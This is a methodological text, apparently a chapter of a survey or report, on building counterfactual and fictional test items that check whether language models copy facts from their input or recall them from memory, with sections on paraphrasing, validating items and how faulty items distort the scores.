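The remedy is to alter the same fact twice. Suppose a model that ignores the object writes the value *v* with probability *q*(*v*). With Lisbon in one copy and Oslo in the other, and independent answers, the chance of matching both is

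P(both match) = *q*(Lisbon) × *q*(Oslo)

Random guesses among the continents would match both with probability 1/49, or about 2%. A model that always gives its most probable answer cannot match both by luck, because it would write the same city twice if it did not read the object.

In *Context or Knowledge*, a study of how models report where their answers came from, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) prepared two counterfactual values for each of 155 facts across eight relations, including continent, capital and official language. The sentences within each item have the same number of tokens, which the experiments required because they copied internal states from one run to another. In any test, matching lengths also rules out length as an explanation for differences in the answers, but it leaves fewer replacements to choose from.

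*Encode Once, Answer Many* uses invented values in its pairs, which makes lucky matches even rarer. Its base model, Qwen3-4B, gave the right invented value for 0.4% of the questions without the passage and 93.8% with it. It got both copies right in 88.6% of pairs and gave the value from the other copy in only 0.2% of answers, so luck explains almost none of the correct answers.

Pairs also show whether the choice of replacement affects the model's behaviour. For example, a model might copy Oslo but change Lisbon back to Warsaw, which a test with only one altered copy per fact would miss.

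### Sets of several triples

Inputs for data-to-text generation usually contain more than one triple, and a change to one can clash with the others. Take this set:

- (Marie Curie, date of birth, 7 November 1867)
- (Marie Curie, place of birth, Warsaw)
- (Warsaw, country, Poland)
- (Marie Curie, date of death, 4 July 1934)

If Lisbon replaces Warsaw only in the second triple, the third no longer connects to the rest, and the model can see from it which city is missing. If Lisbon replaces Warsaw everywhere, the set also falsely places Lisbon in Poland. If Portugal replaces Poland as well, the third triple is true again and only Curie's birthplace is wrong. All three versions are legitimate but test different things, so the tester has to choose one and use it throughout. Testers usually list the replacements first (Warsaw → Lisbon, Poland → Portugal), then apply them to every mention.

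Replacing the subject throughout a set of triples can leave some of them true. For example, if Einstein replaces Curie in (Marie Curie, award received, Nobel Prize in Physics), the new triple is also true, because Einstein won that prize too. The tester should therefore check each triple in the set.

Replacement dates must at least be in the right order, because dates drawn independently can easily make someone die before being born. Axelsson and Skantze prevented most such cases by sorting the new dates, so that the earliest original date received the earliest replacement. Sorting did not help with dates inside names. In one of their altered graphs, a person born in 1975 takes part in a sporting event of 1970, because the program did not treat the year in the event's name as a date. Sorting also does not control the gaps between dates, so Curie could be born in 1650 and die in 1934.

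Tighidet and colleagues go further in *MemoReason*, where annotators write rules for each document before a program replaces its contents. The rules cover several kinds of constraint:

- **Sums:** if a text reports fourteen casualties, nine injured and five dead, the new numbers must still add up.
- **Fixed gaps:** if one event came a year after another, the new years must also differ by one.
- **Ranges:** new values stay in an interval around the old ones, so that nobody lives to 800.
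- **Plurals:** a number before "players" must be at least two.
- **Links:** a country and the adjective for its people must change together, and a year must fall in the century that the text gives for it.

A solver then looks for numbers that satisfy all the rules at once. In the casualty example, it needs whole numbers *t*, *i* and *d* within their permitted ranges such that

*t* = *i* + *d*

Sets of triples need fewer of these rules than passages do, since they have no running text around the values, so plurals rarely matter. But a set can contain totals, ages and dates, which must agree with its other triples. If a set lists two of Curie's children, a triple for her number of children cannot have the object "one".

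Incoherent sets can also change how the model writes. In Axelsson and Skantze's counterfactual data, ChatGPT wrote that a gallery held someone's paintings "despite" the painter being a pharaoh. The triples contained both facts but no contrast between them, so the researchers reasonably counted "despite" as added information. But the odd combination came from the random replacement, and ChatGPT would have been less likely to add the word if the set had been coherent.

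Testers also have to choose between altering one triple and altering all of them. If only one triple in a set of seven is false, testers know which stored fact it contradicts, and the other six show how often the model makes ordinary mistakes in the same text. However, the true triples may prompt the model to recall the right answer. If the false triple says Curie was born in Lisbon, but the others still give her date of birth, her husband and her Nobel Prizes, those details point to the woman born in Warsaw. The result therefore measures whether the model copies a false fact when the rest of the set strongly prompts it to recall the true one.

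Altering every triple removes many of these reminders and produces more conflicts per text. These conflicts are not independent tests, because a model that corrects one value may well correct the rest. If the subject has changed too, each conflict concerns the new subject, and the tester has to check seven facts about that person. Tighidet and colleagues varied the share of entities in their documents that were replaced with invented ones. Accuracy fell as the share rose towards half and partly recovered as it approached 100%. A mixture of familiar and unfamiliar content can therefore be harder for a model than entirely new content, so results from partly and fully altered sets should not be averaged.

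### Making the fictional version

Axelsson and Skantze used GPT-3 to make up the names for their fictional version. For each Wikidata class in a graph, such as "city", they gave it one or more real examples and asked for new names for a short story. They asked for names without descriptions, so new that nobody would recognise them.

A language model asked to invent names may still return names that belong to somebody. Tighidet and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a much stricter prompt, which bans ordinary first names such as Lucien and Margaux, slight changes to real names, and endings such as "-ton" and "-bridge" that suggest an English town. The names must also be easy for an English speaker to pronounce and contain no accented letters. The researchers then searched for each name on Wikipedia and the web, and people reviewed the results. A tester would have to search for Ilvane Dorrick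 too, since "Dorrick" could pass for an English surname.

Invented names also have to fit together. If a country is called Quelmoor, its people might be Quelmoorians, and calling them Varnish would give the model a puzzle that has nothing to do with memory. In *MemoReason*, the item writer produces numbered lists of candidates, aiming for fifteen per entity. The third country on one list matches the third nationality on another, so a program can take the same position from every list and get a coherent set. The prompt also requires names to suit what they refer to, so a court should not sound like a company, and a left-wing party should not sound conservative.

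A description can reveal the original subject even when every name has been replaced. For example, Tighidet and colleagues note that a model may connect the phrase "the greatest sprinter" to a real athlete, whatever name the text uses. They softened such phrases where they could. With triples, the risk comes from rare combinations of facts. If Ilvane Dorrick has Nobel Prizes in both physics and chemistry, the model can infer that the original data were about Marie Curie.

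Dates and numbers cannot be fictional in the way names can, because every date is a real date. An invented person can have any birth date, so the tester only has to choose new values and keep them consistent. Other invented objects can be ambiguous. Mille and colleagues replaced objects as well as subjects with invented names, including "Horizon Stitcher", which could be a job, a book or a ship. The model can identify which it is only from the relation, so the sentence may be harder to write than the factual version.

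The same invented name can appear in several inputs with unrelated facts. This is harmless if the tested model receives each input separately. If several inputs share one conversation, an earlier one may contain a different fact about the same name, and the "fictional" triple then conflicts with it.

### Random draws, rules and language models

Drawing a replacement value at random from a knowledge graph takes almost no effort and gives the tester full control over a single triple. The program changes one value, records the old and the new one, and can repeat the draw exactly if the tester saves the random seed. However, it cannot judge whether the new triple is plausible or offensive. Axelsson and Skantze had to regenerate their data after finding statements about people connected to the Holocaust that readers could have taken as Holocaust denial. Any method that attaches random facts to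 real people needs a filter for such statements. Fame makes the problem worse, because false claims do the most harm when they are about the people for whom models can recall the most facts.

Written rules make altered sets more plausible, but they take work. Tighidet and colleagues estimate that annotating 100 documents took about 200 hours, including writing questions and answers. Claude had drafted everything first, but people had to correct almost half of the question–answer pairs. Triples should take much less work, because the graph already gives the class of each value, and general rules about lifespans and the order of dates apply to every person in it.

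A language model can choose the replacement and write it into the text. *COFFEQA* (2026) uses this method to create training data for question answering. The model classifies the type of the original answer, proposes another entity, and changes the passage as little as possible so that it supports the new answer. With single triples, the knowledge graph supplies the type and a program can replace the object without a rewrite, so the tester only needs a way to choose the entity. A language model is a poor choice for this because it will probably choose familiar and plausible values more often, and it may make the same factual errors as the tested model. The tester also cannot tell how likely each value was to be chosen.

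Language models save the most work on longer texts, but also make the most mistakes in them. Monea and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write a paragraph for each of their false triples. In a sample of 100, only 79% of the paragraphs stated the false fact without supporting the true one. Automatic filters raised this to 97%, but left paragraphs for only 6,090 of the 21,308 triples. Even a paragraph that passes the filters can hint at the true fact. For example, the one that credits Nintendo with iOS 8 describes users connecting their Nintendo devices to iPhones and iPads.

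For most tests of data-to-text generation, a random draw with a few rules is therefore the best way to make the counterfactual version. The program takes an object of the same class from the graph, excludes true values and the model's own answer, and checks the dates and totals. A language model is more useful for the fictional version because a graph of real things contains no invented names. When the relation is changed, a person has to approve each pair of relations and check the resulting facts. If the graph does not list Curie's homes, for example, neither a random draw nor a general rule can detect that "residence" makes her triple true.

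## Paraphrasing the altered facts

The same false fact can produce opposite results depending on the prompt's wording. Fouilhé and colleagues gave the open-weight model Qwen3-14B false statements about capital cities, such as that the capital of Poland is London. When a question followed the statement, the model almost always preferred the false city. When it had to continue a sentence like "Of course, the capital of Poland is", it preferred the true capital 95% of the time. A tester who uses only one wording cannot tell how much it affects the result.

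### Facts, questions and passages

A tester can reword the altered fact, the instruction or question that goes with it, or a longer passage written around the fact.

In data-to-text generation the fact is a triple, so rewording it mostly means changing the relation's label, such as from "place of birth" to "birthplace" or "born in". If the model writes "Lisbon" under one label and "Warsaw" under another, then whether it copies the triple or recalls the real birthplace depends partly on the label. The tester could also supply the fact as a sentence, but the model can then repeat "Marie Curie was born in Lisbon" word for word, so the test no longer measures whether it can put data into words. Sentences are more useful when the model has to answer a question about them.

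Rewording the instruction or question shows whether the result depends on the wording. The new version has to set the same task. "Describe this record in one sentence" can be replaced with "Put this record into a sentence", but not with "Write a sentence about this person", which encourages the model to answer from memory.

Placing the false fact in a passage tests whether the model can find it among other statements and use it, although those statements can also contain clues to the true fact.

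A model that writes "Lisbon" may have used the meaning of the input, or it may only be repeating a name it has just seen. One way to tell is to negate the false statement. Fouilhé and colleagues changed statements like "The capital of Poland is London" to "The capital of Poland is not London". A model that uses the meaning should then stop preferring London. Pythia-160M, a very small model, preferred the false city in 96% of cases before the change and 97% after it, so it was apparently repeating the name. For Pythia-12B, which is about 75 times larger, the share fell from 51% to 9%.

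A question can also ask for something that follows from the false fact but does not appear in the input. If Curie was born in Lisbon, she was born in Portugal, and a model can answer "Portugal" only by working from Lisbon. *Untangle the KNOT* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) introduces a dataset that includes such questions. In its example, a document says that the footballer Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami, but the model has learned that he plays for Barcelona. In the test set, 3,887 questions ask for something the document states, such as his club. Another 1,136 require a further step that the question spells out, such as finding the league his club plays in, and 510 require the model to work out the steps itself, such as those needed to find which city he lives in.

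The models of the time did well when the document stated the answer and much worse when they had to reason from it. But a wrong answer to a reasoning question is hard to interpret, because the model may have ignored the document, or it may have used the new club and then named the wrong league. Monea and colleagues put the reasoning in the text rather than the question. In one version of Fakepedia, the paragraph implies the false triple through a second false triple instead of stating it directly.

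### Writing and checking the paraphrases

A workable procedure has five steps:

1. Fix the triple. Every paraphrase has to state (Marie Curie, place of birth, Lisbon) and nothing else.
2. Choose the dimensions along which the wording may vary, such as word order or formality, and write several versions for each.
3. Check that each version means the same as the original.
4. Remove near-duplicates, such as two sentences that differ only in a comma.
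5. Label all the versions with the fact they came from, and keep them together in the analysis.

For the second step, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, offer a ready-made list of 19 ways to word a false fact. These fall under four dimensions: grammatical form, the source the speaker gives, how certain the speaker sounds, and tone. They worded each of 3,462 false facts in all 19 ways, then asked open models of up to 30 billion parameters two yes-or-no questions about each fact, one about the true answer and one about the false one. Averaged over 16 models, commands ("Remember that London is the capital of France"), formal language, appeals to authority and sentences addressed to a small child ranked high for getting models to accept the false fact. Hedges, questions and reports of someone else's belief ranked low. The rankings show which wordings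 models accept more often, but not by how much.

Many of the 19 types change the claim rather than paraphrase it. "My brother believes the capital of France is London" can be true while the capital is Paris, so a model that answers "Paris" has not contradicted its input. Testers who want to know whether a model follows its input should use only rewordings that preserve the claim. Changing the formality preserves the claim but still seems to affect the answers, so the factual, counterfactual and fictional versions of an item should all use the same wordings.

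These are possible paraphrases of the Lisbon triple:

| What changes | Paraphrase | Same meaning? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (plain statement) | Marie Curie was born in Lisbon. | Yes |
| Noun instead of verb | Marie Curie's birthplace was Lisbon. | Yes |
| Word order | Lisbon is where Marie Curie was born. | Yes |
| Emphasis | It was in Lisbon that Marie Curie was born. | Yes |
| Tone | Marie Curie? Born in Lisbon. | Yes |
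| Choice of verb | Marie Curie came from Lisbon. | No |

The last sentence is faulty because people can come from a city they were not born in. A model could therefore write that Curie was born in Warsaw without contradicting its input.

To catch such errors, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Context Faithfulness in Large Language Models*, used a natural language inference model, a program that judges whether one sentence follows from another. If *s* is the original statement and *s′* the paraphrase, they required both

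*s* ⇒ *s′* and *s′* ⇒ *s*

Checking only that the paraphrase follows from the triple would let through "Marie Curie was born in Portugal" for a triple that gives her birthplace as Lisbon, even though the paraphrase is less specific. If a paraphrase failed, ChatGPT tried again up to five times, and the question was dropped if every attempt failed.

Dropping items can slightly bias the result. Li and colleagues lost some further questions because ChatGPT could not write acceptable longer evidence for them. When shown a single contradicting sentence, GPT-4 gave its remembered answer 50.0% of the time on the full set of well-known questions and 48.8% of the time on those that remained, so it had done so more often on the lost questions. Li and colleagues also warn that the inference model is itself a language model with a memory, which may affect how it assesses false statements.

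The fifth step matters because ten paraphrases of one fact are not ten independent tests. If *N* is the total number of outputs, *m* the number of paraphrases per fact and *ρ* the correlation between outputs for the same fact, the outputs are worth about as much as

*N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With 200 facts, ten paraphrases each and a correlation of 0.6, the 2,000 outputs are worth about 312. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, deals with a similar problem, five models answering questions about the same facts, by grouping the answers by fact in the regression. Testers should also avoid choosing a prompt on some paraphrases of a fact and then reporting results on the others.

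### When the item writer corrects the fact

An item writer that is a language model has a memory too, and probably knows where Marie Curie was born. Asked to reword the Lisbon triple, it can spoil the item in several ways:

- It restores the truth: "Marie Curie, a native of Warsaw, moved to Lisbon."
- It hedges: "Marie Curie was reportedly born in Lisbon."
- It marks the fact as odd: "Surprisingly, Marie Curie was born in Lisbon."

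If a paraphrase restores the true fact, the text no longer conflicts with the tested model's memory, so the model may have copied its answer of "Warsaw" rather than recalled it. A hedge keeps the false fact but makes it seem doubtful, and a word like "surprisingly" marks it as unusual. All three changes make the tested model appear to rely on its memory more than it does.

Liu and colleagues tried to prevent this in their prompt for GPT-3.5, which wrote the items. They took prominent entities and their connected facts from Wikidata, then swapped one entity for a similar one so that a single triple in each set was false. GPT-3.5 had to write a passage from the triples in the role of a journalist, including every statement. They instructed it to "just accept it and faithfully describe this counterfactual info" if it noticed any counterfactual information. They also banned words like "interesting"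 or "surprising" that would alert readers.

The prompt bans expressions of surprise but does not mention hedges such as "reportedly" or forbid adding the true value. Its worked example uses Messi's move to Inter Miami, which happened in 2023, so GPT-3.5 got a rule about false facts but no example of a false fact. The sample passage also calls Messi "the Argentine star", although the triples do not give his nationality.

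A passage can still hint at the true fact. One in the finished set places Niaqornat, a settlement in Greenland, in the London Borough of Waltham Forest. It contains no hedge and does not mention Greenland, but it calls Niaqornat a "remote hamlet", which describes the real place much better than anywhere in London. Human annotators checked that each document contained the false fact and that each question followed its intended pattern, and 8.0% of the questions failed. Checking for the false fact would not catch a hint like this one.

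Paraphrasing can also change what a question asks. Liu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write five versions of each question. Some are inventive, such as one that asks which country's name to write on an envelope addressed to Faiyum, a city in Egypt. But one of the five questions meant to ask which country a place called Paradise is in gives away the country and asks for something else: "Is Paradise located in a province or a territory of Canada?"

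For single sentences, the safest solution is to hide the fact from the item writer. Li and colleagues did this with PopQA, a set of questions made from Wikidata triples, by rewording each relation's question template instead of the individual questions. A tester could likewise ask for versions of "[person] was born in [place]" and fill in Curie and Lisbon afterwards, so that the item writer never sees Curie's name and cannot change Lisbon back to Warsaw. However, all the birthplace items in the test set then share the same few wordings.

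Templates are too rigid for varied passages, so testers have to prompt a model to write the text and then check it. *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* (2025) describes using GPT-4o to invent false answers and supporting text, discarding its refusals, and checking each pair in a new chat. About 96% of the true-or-false items and 98% of the others passed. These rates may be too high because GPT-4o checked its own output.

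Searching the text for the true answer is not enough either. *Hallucination Augmented Recitations for Language Models* (2023) reports that many supposedly false answers were true ones in another form, such as "30s" for 1930. A search for "Warsaw" would miss "the Polish capital".

### From swapped names to written passages

In 2023, Xie and colleagues compared two ways of presenting a false answer. In one, they took an account a model had given from memory and replaced the answer with another name, producing text such as "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument". When they then asked for the capital, ChatGPT still answered "Washington D.C.", and the largest models they tested were especially likely to answer from memory.

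In the other condition, ChatGPT wrote a new passage supporting the false answer. Xie and colleagues kept the passage only if an inference model classified it as supporting that answer, and 99% of the 200 classifications they checked by hand were right. The same models now mostly chose the false answer. Given two such passages, ChatGPT chose the answer from its memory in only 3.7% of the cases in which it chose either answer, and GPT-4 in 8.9%. With one passage supporting each answer, these figures rose to 43.0% and 65.4%.

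Xie and colleagues concluded that models accept false evidence if it is coherent. Longpre and colleagues had found that models tended to stick with memorized answers despite contrary evidence. Jeripity Venkata also uses coherence to explain the difference between the two results, but concedes that the new experiments do not test this explanation directly.

However, the two conditions differ in more than coherence. The swapped passage still mentions the Washington Monument, which points to the true answer, while the written passages add arguments. One of them calls Néma the capital of the Kingdom of France, cites the French government's website and places the royal palace in Néma. The experiment shows that models from 2023 would accept a well-argued falsehood, but not how much the fluent writing contributed.

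### Thirty-one models and six relations

Fouilhé and colleagues tested the widest range of models, from 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They repeated an earlier experiment on capital cities with 31 open-weight models from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families. Their standard prompt was a false statement followed by a question: "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". They added five relations from ParaConflict, a dataset introduced in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025). They classified the answers by either searching the first ten tokens of output for the true and false values or comparing the probabilities of the two.

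They also measured how many of the facts each model recalled when given no false statement. Across all six relations, recall rose from 13% for the smallest Pythia model to 53% for the largest, and the best Ministral-3 base model reached 78%. Models with at least 1.4 billion parameters recalled 85% or more of the capitals and official languages, but the GPT-2 models and the Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters recalled none of the book authors.

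Larger models gave the remembered answer more often when the prompt contradicted it. The last column of this table shows the rank correlation between a model's size and its share of remembered answers, where +1 would mean that every larger model used its memory more:

| Relation | Prompts | Average share of remembered answers | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country's capital | 47,299 | 30% | +0.48 |
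| Athlete's sport | 532 | 22% | +0.80 |
| Book's author | 500 | 18% | +0.81 |
| Company's headquarters | 500 | 7% | +0.77 |
| Company's founder | 203 | 7% | +0.81 |
| Official language | 193 | 58% | +0.43 |

Part of this correlation must come from larger models recalling more facts, because these shares include facts that a model cannot recall. The correlation is weakest for capitals and official languages, which most of the models could recall. This fits with size mainly affecting which facts models can recall, and to a lesser degree how strongly those facts outweigh the input. The pattern also varies by model family, and among the Pythia models, the larger ones answered from memory less often for company headquarters.

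Fouilhé and colleagues found no consistent effect of post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. It lowered the share of remembered answers by 12.7 percentage points on average in Qwen3 and raised it by 20.9 points in the Instruct versions of Ministral-3. For book authors, the 8-billion-parameter models of the two families moved about 60 points in opposite directions. But all models received plain text without the chat formatting that assistants normally get, and could write only ten tokens, so the results may not show how the post-trained models behave in ordinary use.

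All 31 models chose the false answer more often when the short false statement was replaced with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens. The median increase was 19 percentage points, with a range of 1 to 57. The smallest increases were for GPT-2 models that already chose the false answer more than 90% of the time, which left little room for an increase.

Coherence alone does not explain this rise. ParaConflict's passage about France names Beijing as the capital and then mentions Beijing twice more, and repetition alone can have a large effect. When Fouilhé and colleagues stated the false fact twice, all the Pythia models chose the false answer 85–97% of the time. When Li and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same sentence three times, its share of remembered answers on well-known questions fell from 50.0% to 17.3%. Three different wordings lowered it to 11.3%, so paraphrasing adds something, but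 most of the drop came from repetition. Testers should therefore put only one paraphrase of a fact in each prompt. The comparison also changes the format, because ParaConflict's passages end with a question, while its short version has the model complete a sentence.

Unrelated text can have a similar effect. Fouilhé and colleagues inserted a paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question. With 128 tokens of this filler, the rate at which Pythia-2.8B chose the false capital rose from 29% to 93%. When the filler came before the statement instead, the rate was only 41%. The effect was inconsistent outside the Pythia family, with filler raising the share of false answers by 22.8 points in one Ministral-3 model and lowering it by 38.8 points in another. A tester who compares short prompts with long passages therefore needs to run a control passage of the same length on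 every model.

The paper's abstract gives 80 percentage points as the most that a question's wording can change a model's reliance on memory, but the body gives 95. The abstract's figure probably comes from a test of the Pythia models alone, with and without filler, in which wording could shift the answers by 80 points or more. A later test of all 31 models, without filler, found a maximum shift of 95.0 points, for Qwen3-14B, so 95 is the correct upper figure.

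The 95-point difference is between a plain question and a sentence that begins "Of course". That phrase favours the true capital because it suggests that what follows is common knowledge. A fairer comparison is between the question and the bare sentence "The capital of Poland is", which adds no such hint. Qwen3-14B preferred the remembered capital 0% of the time with the question and 71% with the bare sentence, even though the bare sentence repeats the opening of the false statement word for word, which should have made copying easy.

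Wording can also hide other effects. In the earlier experiment, models relied on memory more for countries that appear often in texts. Fouilhé and colleagues confirmed this for 17 of their 31 models but not for Qwen3-14B. But with the standard question, Qwen3-14B gave the remembered capital at most 2.4% of the time in any group of countries, so the groups could differ only slightly, and another wording might have revealed the effect.

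None of these prompts told the model which source to use. Jeripity Venkata did so with five newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 100 questions. When told to use only the document, all five followed the false document practically every time. When told to use their own knowledge, with the same document still in the prompt, they followed it between 6% (GPT-5.5) and 71% (DeepSeek V3) of the time. The two instructions set different tasks, so this difference is not a paraphrase effect, but the result suggests that rewording can have little effect when the instruction is clear. A test of data-to-text generation should still combine such an instruction with several wordings, and report the lowest and highest scores as well as the average.

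## Checking that machine-written test items are valid

A faulty item can make a model that follows its input appear to answer from memory, or the reverse. For example, if an item writer silently changes the false answer "Lisbon" back to the true answer "Warsaw", a model that copies "Warsaw" is labelled "recalled". Testers therefore need to check their items before they run the test.

An item consists of the input that the tested model will see and a key that lists which output counts as copied and which as recalled. A valid item meets five conditions:

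- It is true, false or about invented things, as the tester intended.
- It is well formed: the subject and the object suit the relation, and the direction is clear.
- A writer could put it into words without contradicting another part of the input.
- It differs from the source fact only where the tester meant to change it.
- Its key matches what the input really says and what the tested model has really stored.

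### Faults in the facts

An altered triple can turn out to be true by accident if its relation allows several correct objects. Marie Curie won Nobel Prizes in both physics and chemistry, so replacing one prize with the other does not make the triple false. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), a study of models' internal workings, takes about 1,200 true facts and replaces each object with another one that occurs with the same relation. It excludes only the object in the record itself. If the pool contains *m* objects and *t* of them are true of the subject, the chance of drawing another true one is

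(*t* − 1) / (*m* − 1)

A counterfactual triple is invalid if the replacement answer is also true. When the replacement is drawn at random from a pool, the chance of this is zero for birthplaces, as long as the pool does not list the same place under two names. For a person who speaks three of the 15 languages in a pool, excluding the original answer leaves 14 languages, two of which are also true, so the chance is 2/14, or about 14%.

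Looking up the new triple in a knowledge graph removes objects that the graph lists as true, but a triple missing from the graph may still be true. The dataset in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* avoids this problem by including only facts, from 15 relations, for which asserting another object implies that the original is wrong. This check is safer, but it excludes relations such as "award received".

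The source fact may also be wrong. Axelsson and Skantze acknowledge that their "factual" data from Wikidata may contain false triples, through vandalism or honest mistakes. Suppose Wikidata gives Kraków as Curie's birthplace and the tester changes it to Lisbon. A model that correctly recalls Warsaw gives an answer not in the key, and the tester counts it as invented. Comparing each source fact with a second reference work, or with several models' closed-book answers, can expose such errors.

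Altering triples in bulk can easily produce many with the wrong types. *OSU CompLing at the GEM’24 Data-to-Text task* (Allen, Lewis and colleagues, 2024) describes how a team from Ohio State University altered triples from WebNLG. They assigned a subject type and an object type by hand to each of 372 relations, then swapped names of the same type. Each relation got one pair of types whatever the topic, although some relations, such as "creator", appear with both foods and comic-book characters. A swap could therefore put a food into a set of triples about a show. The paper's example also gives "birthDate" the types person and location. That may only be a slip in the text, but the same error in the data would put a place where a date belongs. A program can compare the finer classes in Wikidata and check that dates look like dates. A person could also read one altered triple for each of the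 372 relations, which would expose many of the remaining errors.

Sorting dates prevents most cases where a person's death comes before their birth, but it works only on the dates in the input. In the data of Kochelka and colleagues, one triple dated an album by the Czech singer Karel Kryl to 1848, and the model Llama 4 Scout rejected the date because it came before his birth. This shows that the model had stored something about when Kryl lived, but not necessarily the album's release date, which the item was supposed to test. A date check should therefore use the subject's real dates of birth and death, even if the input leaves them out.

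"Fictional" items are invalid if their names belong to real things. Allen and colleagues asked gpt-3.5-turbo for "realistic-sounding" names of each type, and in one of the resulting triples, beef enchiladas with cilantro lime rice contain almond flour. The dish is real, and a model may well have stored its ingredients, so the triple is closer to a counterfactual one. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), a study of which sources models prefer when facts conflict, removes invented proper names that have an article in the English Wikipedia. This check misses obscure people and places, but models are less likely to have stored facts about those. A more direct check is to ask the tested model about the name several times without the triple, and to discard the name if the answers agree.

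### Faults in the wording and the key

The model that writes the items can reintroduce the true value in wording that a search would miss, so a person or another model has to check each text against its triple.

A text can also be too garbled to serve as a test item. *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (Sun, Shang and colleagues, 2026) includes evidence about school arrests in which 75 middle school students "under court" were "making sure they 'complete college'". The paper uses this example to show that its method rightly falls back on the model's own knowledge when the evidence contradicts itself. In a copying test, however, a model might ignore such a sentence because it makes no sense, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the model's stored knowledge had overridden the text.

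Changing a single word can break an item if the rest of the item depends on that word. *CROP* (Li, He and Du, 2026), a paper on training small models with feedback from larger ones, gives an example from mathematics. In the original problem, the mean of the nine numbers 9, 99, 999 and so on has nine different digits. GPT-5.1 replaced "mean" with "median" and left the rest unchanged. The median is 99,999, so the new problem contradicts itself. An item built from triples has the same fault if it moves a person's birthplace to a city in another country but still places that city in the old country.

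Labels with an unclear direction, such as "child", need a human check. The tester can show two people the triple on its own, ask each who the parent is, and rewrite the label if they disagree.

The answer key should not come from the model that writes the item, because if the model changes the item, it may change the key to match. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) describes a set of 5,781 conflicts, 1,734 of them partly synthetic. GPT-5 wrote conflicting evidence, but the labels came from the original datasets or from human annotators. Keeping the key separate is simple with triples, since the program that draws the counterfactual answer, such as Lisbon, can also write it into the key. The source facts still need checking, though. Kochelka and colleagues used Mistral Medium 3.5 to turn questions and answers into triples, so any mistake it made could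 have passed into all three versions of the item.

Testers should drop items that may offend, even if they are otherwise valid. Axelsson and Skantze warn that even their regenerated data may offend, because the swaps are random. It is safer to exclude relations such as "cause of death" and "convicted of" from the start, along with people connected to atrocities, and to read every item about a living person before publishing the set.

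### What invalid items do to the scores

Suppose a language model writes 200 counterfactual items and silently restores the truth in 12 of them. The key still lists the false value as copied and the true value as recalled. A model that copies perfectly will write the true value for those 12 items, because that is what its input says. The tester will then report

12 / 200 = 6% recall

although the model has recalled nothing. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 10%, so an ordinary significance test would confirm an effect that does not exist. Adding more items from the same writer would only make the wrong answer look more precise.

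The general formula follows from the rates *c* and *r* for copying and recall. On a restored item both routes lead to the true value, as they do with any true triple. If *f* is the share of restored items, the measured recall is

(1 − *f*)*r* + *f*(*c* + *r*) = *r* + *fc*

When *f* is 6%, a model that recalls 1% of the time and otherwise copies appears to recall 6.9% of the time, and one that recalls 10% of the time appears to recall 15.4%. The tenfold difference between the two models therefore appears to be only about twofold.

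Accidental truths hide recall instead. If Curie's prize in physics becomes her prize in chemistry, a model that ignores the input may still write "chemistry" from memory, and the tester will count it as copied. Let *g* be the share of accidentally true items, and *h* the chance that a recalled answer to such an item is the altered value. The measured recall is then

*r*(1 − *gh*)

If 20 of 200 items are accidentally true and *h* is 1, a model that always answers from memory scores 90% recall instead of 100%, and a model that does so 10% of the time scores 9%.

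Restored truths are therefore the more serious fault in a test of models that mostly copy. They add nearly *f* to the measured recall rate however low the real rate is, while accidental truths remove only a fraction of the real rate. For models that rely heavily on memory, accidental truths are the more serious fault.

Incoherent items distort the comparison with factual inputs. If random swaps make 5% of the counterfactual items impossible to put into words and leave the factual ones intact, the faulty items can account for up to 5 percentage points of the gap between the two versions. Testers should remove any faulty items they can identify, along with their factual and fictional counterparts, and recalculate the scores.

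### A checking procedure

The cheapest checks should come first, so that people and language models only have to read items that a program cannot reject:

1. **Rules.** A program checks types and dates, and confirms that only the intended part of the triple has changed. It then puts the triple into a fixed sentence template and scores the result with the key. A template always copies, so any score below 100% copied reveals a fault in the item, the key or the scoring.
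2. **Lookup.** The program searches the knowledge graph for each counterfactual triple and each invented name. If the relation allows several objects, someone also searches the web.
3. **Critic.** A language model reads each machine-written text next to its triple and lists the differences. It does not have to judge whether the triple is true.
4. **Human review.** People read a random sample of the accepted items without knowing the critic's comments. They also read some rejected items, to see whether the critic is throwing away good ones.

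If the reviewers find a fault with a general cause, such as a badly typed relation, the tester should correct the cause, regenerate the items and draw a new sample. Correcting only the sampled items would leave the same fault in the rest.

*Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), which tests models on documents that disagree, also uses a language model before human review, to check that the documents support every answer in the key. Human reviewers later reject records that mix up two entities, contain unsupported answers, give the answer away or ask about the wrong fact. A record that fails at any stage is discarded.

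### How well language models detect faults

Allen and colleagues tested how well GPT-4 could find errors in sentences that OpenAI's models had written from factual, counterfactual and fictional triples. The first author checked 99 English and 99 Spanish examples by hand. GPT-4 found 44% of the errors in English and 50% in Spanish, but only 31% of its objections in English and 36% in Spanish were justified.

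The English sample had only nine errors, so these percentages are rough. They imply that GPT-4 found four of the nine and rejected about nine good sentences. Discarding everything it rejected would have reduced the error rate from 9% to about 6%, but would also have removed those good sentences.

Many of the false alarms occurred because GPT-4 judged sentences against real-world facts instead of the triple. It rejected "Chicago is part of Linn County, Oregon", which matched the triple exactly, because Chicago is in Illinois. After filtering, the English set had 500 factual, 437 fictional and 378 counterfactual examples. If it began with 500 of each, as the total of 1,500 suggests, GPT-4 removed almost a quarter of the counterfactual examples and none of the factual ones.

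This would bias a conflict test as well as shrink it. A critic is most likely to reject a falsehood that contradicts a well-known fact, and the tested model has probably learned the same fact. The remaining items would therefore tend to conflict least with what the tested model has learned.

A warning in the prompt may not stop a model from rejecting valid test items because they are counterfactual. The English instructions did not mention false triples. The Chinese ones told GPT-4 that some of the content might not be factual, but it still rejected good counterfactual sentences in Chinese, often after checking their facts.

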